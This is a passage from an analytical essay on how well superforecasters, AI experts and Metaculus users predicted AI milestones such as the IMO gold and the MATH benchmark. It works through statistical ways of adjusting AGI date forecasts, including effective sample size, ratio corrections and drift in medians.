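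Superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage, around October. By then, at least one participant had quoted Steinhardt's earlier results as a warning against underestimating future progress. The superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low, so missing the news about Minerva can't fully explain their error.

The experts' final median forecast for MATH in 2024 was about 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the outcome a 21.4% chance, but would have given a score as high as o1's 94.8% only about 5%. The institute therefore probably scored them on a result from the middle of 2024, before o1 reached that score. The lead time would then be about 20 months.

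Steinhardt had ranked the experts above the superforecasters before these questions resolved, and the institute's review supports that ranking. He had judged experts more harshly the year before, based on hallway conversations. He suspected that people think harder when they have to write down a number and can earn a little money for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites his work as showing that AI experts systematically underestimated benchmarks at first and became better calibrated by the second year. But the experts may only seem to have improved because he judged them on casual remarks the first year and on considered forecasts the second.

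### Training costs and efficiency

The tournament gives some indication of whether forecasters underestimated gains in efficiency, which Metaculus's resolved compute questions didn't test. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts participants' answers into yearly growth rates. Superforecasters' answers imply that better methods would make training 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and answers from experts in all fields imply 1.4 to 1.7 times. Epoch AI later estimated about three times.

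Both groups also expected spending on the largest training runs to grow slowly. Superforecasters expected growth of 6% to 11% a year from $35 million, and experts expected 6% to 20% a year from $60 million. Metaculus recorded a cost of $178 million for a run that probably took place in 2023. At each group's fastest rate, spending would take six years to reach that level on the experts' figures and more than 15 years on the superforecasters'.

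These rates may be averages over decades, in which case participants could have expected faster growth at first. Epoch's efficiency figure is also an estimate rather than a resolved outcome. But the gaps in both spending and efficiency are large, and they suggest that participants underestimated AI progress.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

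This is less surprising than superforecasters' reputation might suggest. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds few earlier studies that compare such groups, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. It is a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure compares the analysts with the forecasting project's best method of combining forecasts, and the method accounts for part of the difference.

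Equal accuracy overall is compatible with a clear difference on AI, because superforecasters did better elsewhere. Two climate questions, also about technical progress, went the other way:

| Result in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

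On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. The experts were also more optimistic about AI, and in that case it made their forecasts more accurate. The experts' optimism in both fields may be a coincidence, since the climate and AI experts were mostly different people. But it is a reason not to assume that the AI experts did better because they understood AI better.

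Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gives weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

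Neither rule would have worked well on MATH. Assuming no change after Minerva would have meant forecasting a record of 50.3%. Extending the trend of 2.9 points a month that Steinhardt had measured in July 2022 would have put the forecast above 100% before the end of 2023. The rules' good overall results therefore don't mean that AI benchmarks were easy to forecast.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about risk

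The institute found that correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's organizers had hoped that short-range accuracy would help settle disagreements about the long-range future. If the people who forecast best over two or three years had also given a higher risk of catastrophe by 2100, for example, that would have been some reason to take the higher figure seriously.

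With 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the test could have missed a weaker one. Random error in the accuracy scores makes a real correlation look smaller. Most participants also had similar scores, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

The test also combined all the subjects, so someone who was unusually good at forecasting AI could have an average overall score because of the energy questions. And it compared accuracy with beliefs about catastrophe, which are different from beliefs about when AGI will arrive, since a person can expect AGI soon and consider it safe. The result is a good reason not to dismiss either side's risk estimates because of its short-range record, but it doesn't show whether the people who came closest on the olympiad gold predicted earlier dates for AGI.

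More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.

### The expert panel since 2025

The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It asks them new questions about AI each month. Many of its forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so there is little evidence yet of its accuracy.

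The experts' spring forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 looks too low, because Mythos Preview had nearly reached it by 8 May. But some panelists may have answered after that result came out, which would make their forecasts more cautious than they look.

A second forecast concerns ForecastBench, the institute's own test of how well AI systems forecast. In February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July the institute was reporting in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The systems had not been shown to be more accurate, and the margins of error were wide. For Cassi AI's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value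 of 0.41.

Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has even matched superforecasters. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If AI wins that round, the 2028 forecast will have been too late. The forecast is still unresolved, but early signs suggest it was too cautious.

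The institute draws a stronger conclusion in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*: recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress, but a few early results aren't enough to show how far off the newer forecasts are.

Some of LEAP's other forecasts will be hard to score. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. As with other distant deadlines, an early success would be only weak evidence that 60% was too low.

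Another question asked what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate can still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A reader pointed out in *A major flaw* (2025) that a forecast of how other people will vote is not the probability of the outcome, and the institute corrected its report.

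### Comparing the groups with Metaculus

The questions were most alike on the olympiad gold. In November 2021, Metaculus users gave it about an 8% chance by 2025, almost the same as the 8.6% the AI experts gave in 2022. But Metaculus required an open-source system, while the institute counted the private models of July 2025. Metaculus users also made their forecast up to a year earlier, before Minerva. Since they had less information and their condition was harder to meet, they did at least as well as the experts on this question and clearly better than the superforecasters.

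In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 83%. The experts' median in October was about 80%, although they had three more months of news. Three points is too small a difference to rank the two groups, particularly if only a handful of experts answered.

On QuALITY, Metaculus users expected too much progress by January 2025, while both groups in the tournament expected too little. This doesn't show that Metaculus users were more optimistic in October 2022, because their last forecast may date from well after that, by which point GPT-4 had raised expectations.

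Whole sets of questions are even harder to compare. In the earlier Metaculus tournament, Prieto's percentiles for benchmark forecasts made 22 months ahead averaged 0.47, almost exactly unbiased. For the three test scores in the 2022 tournament, the average was 0.88 for superforecasters and 0.70 for experts. But many of Prieto's benchmarks tested image recognition, while all three tests in the 2022 tournament were for language models, which improved unusually fast after 2022. The difference in averages may therefore be due more to the tests than to the forecasters.

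The groups' AGI dates follow the same order as their olympiad forecasts. The tournament asked when a system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. That is harder than Metaculus's "weakly general AI" but easier than its "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car with a robot. On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weakly general AI and 2040 for the general one. The AI experts' median for the tournament's system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, so both groups expected it later than Metaculus users expected the harder general system.

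The tournament's format may have made the superforecasters more cautious. During the discussions, the spread of their estimates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the experts' spread grew by 35%. About 30 superforecasters who have talked one another into agreement provide less evidence than 30 separate opinions, and discussion can reinforce the group's mistake if it starts out too cautious. Their answers also depended on how the question was worded. In a follow-up survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years (by 2072).

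In 2021 or 2022, Metaculus users, Hypermind's forecasters, AI experts and superforecasters all gave too little weight to rapid AI progress in mathematics. Their shared error suggests this progress was hard to foresee, though the groups weren't fully independent. At least one person forecast for both Hypermind and the tournament, and tournament teams cited other people's forecasts in their arguments. The superforecasters' larger error on all four milestones more likely comes from their own habits, such as giving low probabilities to dramatic change. Those habits usually work well on political and economic questions. On AI milestones, Metaculus users probably deserve more trust than superforecasters, but the evidence is too limited to rank Metaculus users against AI experts.

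## What the milestone record implies for the AGI dates

In October 2026 the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Given how the milestone forecasts turned out, a reader could accept those dates, move them earlier because AI progress has so often surprised forecasters, or decide that olympiads and benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI either way.

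### Accepting the medians

The Metaculus crowd has beaten simple baselines on AI questions, most clearly on those that ask for a number or a date. Metaculus's 2023 study gave the general AI question as an example of this type. Forecasters have also revised their date for general AI. In 2023 the median was October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. If forecasters have already taken 26 years off the date, an outsider who takes off a few more may be correcting for a mistake they have already corrected.

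But a 26-year shift also shows how unreliable the median can be, because at least one of those two medians will be off by 13 years or more, whenever general AI arrives.

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025 when a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. That date passed without the Metaculus question resolving, so the median was too early. This miss doesn't show that forecasters expect AGI too soon, because while a question is still open, the only wrong medians we can identify are those that were too early. The selection effect among resolved date questions runs in the opposite direction.

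Lead time is a bigger problem, because most of the evidence that some people forecast well comes from questions about the following year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But 300 days is only a fifth of the wait until the median date for general AI. Metaculus warned in 2023 that a good record across its AI questions, which include ones on export bans and company funding, doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is accurate, though it said the record was still the best evidence available. The medians are a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that the crowd is accurate this far ahead.

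### The case for earlier dates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. The best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

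The largest miss was on when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. More than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about this in December 2024, and their median answer was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

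In October 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast was that an AI program would first be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts in November 2030. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. One tournament may not be enough to settle the question, but the November 2030 date already looks late.

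Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first step as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. If forecasters make the same mistakes about AGI, their AGI dates are too late.

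Forecasters may have stopped making these mistakes, though. Todd says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The small Metaculus crowd had made the opposite mistake on FrontierMath. In February 2025 it expected a score of 65.7% by the end of that year, 25 points above the result. Six months later, Todd forecast less than half that score for a date a year after the crowd's. Both forecasts came from people who followed AI closely, so a general rule of expecting more progress than forecasters do would have improved on Todd's forecast but made the crowd's worse.

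Other parts of the record point toward later dates. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred, and forecasters in Metaculus' 2021 tournament overestimated progress in supercomputers. Todd also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected. The case for earlier dates therefore rests mainly on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming.

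### When ten results count as two

Suppose someone collects ten benchmark questions and finds that eight of the results were above the forecast median. If the forecasts were unbiased and the results independent, the chance of eight or more would be

$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 5.5\%.$$

That looks like fairly good evidence that forecasters were too cautious. But a new training method can raise many scores at once. If every pair of results has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ results carry about as much information as

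$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The standard error of the share above the median rises from 0.16 to 0.37, so a share of 0.8 is less than one standard error from the 0.5 that an unbiased crowd would get on average.

The chance of eight or more results above the median also rises sharply. A common model of shared luck draws one probability for all ten questions, and each result then lands above the median with that probability. If the draw comes from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, which favours values near 0 and 1, the results have a correlation of 0.5 and an unbiased crowd gets eight or more 34% of the time. Collecting more questions of the same kind doesn't help much, because at this correlation even a thousand results carry less information than two independent ones.

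Nobody has measured the correlation between Metaculus' AI questions, and 0.5 is only an illustration. It is probably reasonable, because a single model, o3, won the programming gold, settled an ARC question a year and a half before the median forecast, and raised the FrontierMath record more than tenfold.

The shared cause could itself support earlier dates, because a general method that beat forecasts on so many tests might also bring AGI sooner than expected. That is a good reason to take the method seriously, but forecasters have known about its success since late 2024. It justifies moving today's medians only if forecasters still underrate the method.

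### Multiplying the remaining wait

One rough correction is to work out how much sooner than expected a milestone arrived and shorten the wait for AGI in the same proportion. The table shows the results for five comparisons, starting from the October 2026 median for general AI, which was about four years away.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio | General AI median after applying the ratio |
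|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI gold, December 2024 | 14 months | 2 months | 0.14 | May 2027 |
| IMO gold by any AI, November 2021 | 17.5 years | 3.7 years | 0.21 | September 2027 |
| IMO gold by any AI, October 2024 | 21 months | 9 months | 0.43 | July 2028 |
| IMO gold by an open-source AI, October 2024* | 21 months | 21 months | 1.0 | November 2030 |
| First exaFLOPS supercomputer, end of 2018 | 20 months | 41 months | 2.1 | spring 2035 |

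*This assumes Metaculus accepts a result from July 2026. Metaculus users made the table's two October 2024 forecasts as a single forecast for an open-source AI, and the same is true of the 2021 forecast.

The corrected dates span eight years. One forecast from October 2024 gives either a corrected date of July 2028 or no correction, depending on whether one counts the private gold medal or waits for an open one.

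Applying one ratio to AGI means assuming that the error comes from the forecasters and stays proportional to the wait across questions and forecast dates. The record gives little support for that. In Prieto's data on the 2021 tournament, the tendency to underestimate benchmark progress was strong at four months and had disappeared at 22 months. The ratio of 0.21 comes from people who had not seen Minerva, ChatGPT or o3, while forecasters in 2026 had seen all three. The selection effect among resolved date questions also tends to push the ratios below 1.

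The AGI questions provide a partial test of this method. On 31 August 2025, the median for weakly general AI was 19 April 2027, nearly 20 months away. Applying the 2021 olympiad ratio of 0.21 would have moved it to early January 2026, and the milder ratio of 0.43 would have moved it to May 2026. Both dates passed with the question still open, so anyone who made either correction then would already have had to abandon it, though one open question can't prove that the uncorrected median was better.

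### Several requirements at once

An olympiad question has one main requirement, while each AGI question requires a single system to meet several, so the AGI date depends on whichever requirement takes longest to meet.

Suppose general AI needs three language and reasoning skills, each with a median wait of two years, and one robotic skill with a median wait of four. If the waits are independent and exponential (a skill that hasn't arrived yet is always equally likely to arrive in the next month), the chance that all four are over within $t$ years is

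$$P(t) = \left(1 - 2^{-t/2}\right)^3 \left(1 - 2^{-t/4}\right).$$

This joint probability reaches 50% at about 6.7 years, later than any of the four medians. If the three language skills arrive four times as fast as forecast, with a median of six months each, their medians fall by 75% but the joint median falls by only 39%, to 4.1 years. Instant success on all three would cut only another month or so. In this example, a record of underestimating progress in language and reasoning justifies some correction to the joint forecast, but a much smaller one than the record alone would suggest.

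None of the olympiad, benchmark or computing milestones required a robot to handle anything. A LessWrong post, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, compared systems such as GPT-4o and o3 with the general AI requirements and found them closest on language and reasoning and further behind on robotics and coding. Coding has since improved a great deal. The requirement to assemble a model car may decide the date, but the milestone record doesn't show whether forecasts for it are too early, too late or about right.

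The weakly general question doesn't require a robot, but it does require the system to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game. One trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market bet against it because of that game and the demand for a unified system. A model that can win an IMO gold should easily reach the 75th percentile on the SAT, but someone still has to run the same system on the game and a Turing test and publish the results, which a laboratory has little commercial reason to do. The open-source condition seems to have added about a year to the olympiad date, and requirements like these could delay an AGI date by more than that.

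Definitions matter at least as much when forecasting AI's effects on the economy. In November 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) was February 2039, nearly six years later than the general AI median at the time, though only 156 people had forecast. The quartiles were February 2030 and May 2058, with about a tenth of the probability beyond 2100. Benchmark results are even weaker evidence about this date than about the general AI date, since high scores have so far come without large economic effects.

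These differences support the view that milestones are weak evidence about AGI, but the record is still relevant. The AGI questions require reasoning, among other things, so someone who was sure in 2021 that reasoning would not arrive until 2039 should have moved their AGI date earlier when it arrived in 2025. The differences limit how far that date should move, and the robotic and procedural requirements could mean it shouldn't move at all.

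### How the AGI medians moved

The median AGI dates did not move steadily earlier, as one might expect if forecasters had read each milestone as a sign that AGI was coming sooner than they thought. Each figure in the table had appeared by the date given, and quartiles are in brackets where Metaculus showed them.

| Shown by | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) |
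| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | – |
| August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – June 2030) | July 2032 (Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) |
| 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 – June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | – |
| July 2026 | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 |
| October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

At one point before July 2025, when Anthony's question on weakly general AI had 1,523 forecasters, its median was 21 October 2027, more than five months later than the July median.

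The olympiad gold hardly changed the forecast. On 18 July 2025, the day before OpenAI's announcement, the median on Anthony's question was 2 May 2027. Six weeks later it was 19 April, only 13 days earlier, and both quartiles had moved slightly later. Only 11 new people had forecast in that time, so many of the 1,663 earlier forecasters may not have returned to update. Those who did could reasonably have thought that gold was already likely, or that it had no bearing on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

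By July 2026 the weakly general median had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, even though AI systems had kept setting records. Most or all of that can come from the passage of time. When a date goes by without AGI, the probability on it has to move to later dates. If $F(t)$ is the share of the old forecast that lay before today, the new median $m'$ satisfies

$$F(m') = \frac{1 + F(t)}{2}.$$

Interpolating between the quartiles of the August 2025 forecast for weakly general AI puts about 37% of the probability before late July 2026. If a forecaster had learned only that weakly general AI hadn't arrived by then, their new median would be the old 68th or 69th percentile, in the spring of 2029, about two years later than the old median. The actual median moved by less, so forecasters may have become more confident about fast progress even as their median date slipped. For general AI, the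 same calculation gives a median of 2033 or early 2034, while the actual median was October 2032.

The interpolation is rough, and other things changed too. New people made forecasts, Metaculus withdrew some old predictions, and forecasters may have decided that the rules would be harder to satisfy than they had assumed. Metaculus lets users list and vote on the factors behind a forecast, but the votes don't seem to explain the changes. On Anthony's question in October 2025, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes, while power-grid delays and export controls had none.

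### Predictable drift

A rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probability will move. If $P_t(A)$ is today's probability of an event and $P_{t+1}(A)$ is next month's, then

$$P_t(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[P_{t+1}(A)\right].$$

Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but is sure that next year's benchmark results will raise their estimate to 60%, should say 60% now. Similarly, if the Metaculus probability for a fixed date rose predictably with each new milestone, readers could make a better forecast by adding the next rise in advance.

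The rule doesn't apply to median dates. Someone who always gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next month will see their median move a month later for every month without it, and this is rational. The small chance that AGI arrives each month balances the drift. The move in the median for weakly general AI from 2027 to 2028 is therefore not a reason to expect another delay or to adjust the date for one.

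The probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better test. For weakly general AI by June 2030, the quartiles imply a probability of about 75% in August 2025, 65% in June 2026 (when the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028) and 79% in October 2026. The passage of time alone would have lowered the 75% to about 62% by June 2026, so the news in between probably raised it a little. These estimates don't show a steady rise that readers could have exploited, although three points from one question can't rule one out. The 26-year move in 2022 and 2023 looks more like forecasters learning slowly, but one huge surprise could also have produced it.

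The reversal between July and October 2026 was nearly a year for weakly general AI and about two years for general AI. It coincided with the apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, which may explain part of it. The weakly general date is also hard to interpret because its latest lower quartile is 23 September 2026. If the figures really date from late October, more than a quarter of the probability was on days that had already passed.

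Forgotten forecasts can't fully explain this, because in June the lower quartile was a later date, 11 November. Either Metaculus withdrew many old forecasts with later dates, or some people now think that an existing system meets the requirements and that an administrator will eventually backdate the resolution. A reader who thinks no existing system qualifies can remove the probability on past dates, which moves the median from September 2027 to about autumn 2028, close to where it stood in July.

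### What Christiano said IMO gold would change

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano said in 2022 how his views would change if an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden jump in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%. He would also conclude that he had been too confident about the future in general. Because he said this in advance, he could not easily claim afterward that a surprising result confirmed what he already believed.

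In odds, going from 25% to 40% means going from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of two. His forecast of 8% for the gold therefore implies that he thought it about twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2040 (12.8%) as in one that doesn't (6.4%). It also implies a small change in the other direction if no AI won:

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.08 \times 0.40}{0.92} \approx 23.7\%.$$

Before the result, the two possible changes balance, as they should for a forecaster who can't predict their own next move.

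Christiano promised a somewhat smaller change if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The gold came in the last year and both laboratories' systems failed on problem 6, so this condition was met. He planned no change for a silver, such as AlphaProof's in 2024. He also argued against reading much into the bet, because it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, which had little past investment and almost no trend to extrapolate.

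The post gives no matching probabilities for Eliezer Yudkowsky, but it says gold would be some evidence for his view that the future is hard to predict. In a comment, Yudkowsky stressed that he and Christiano settled on the olympiad only after he had named other events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years and a $10 trillion training run. One reader thought the one bit of credit for a win should shift observers' relative trust in the two men by about 5% rather than double it, and by less in 2025 than in 2022. Christiano largely agreed. After the bet ended, another reader admitted to losing track of what the original disagreement was about.

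Even the full change would have left Christiano more cautious than Metaculus users are now. He would have given transformative AI a 40% chance by 2040, while the much smaller crowd on the Metaculus question gave it about 50% by early 2039. His update was large because he started from a low probability, so it can't simply be added to the forecasts of people who already expected more progress.

Doubling the odds that general AI arrives by any given date would move the October 2026 median from November 2030 to about the end of 2028. But the forecasters have known about the olympiad gold for more than a year, so their forecasts should already include most of the change it justifies. Raising the odds by a fifth seems easier to defend, given how closely related the surprises were, and would move the median about seven months earlier, to April 2030. Between July and October, the forecasters moved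 the median more than three times that far.
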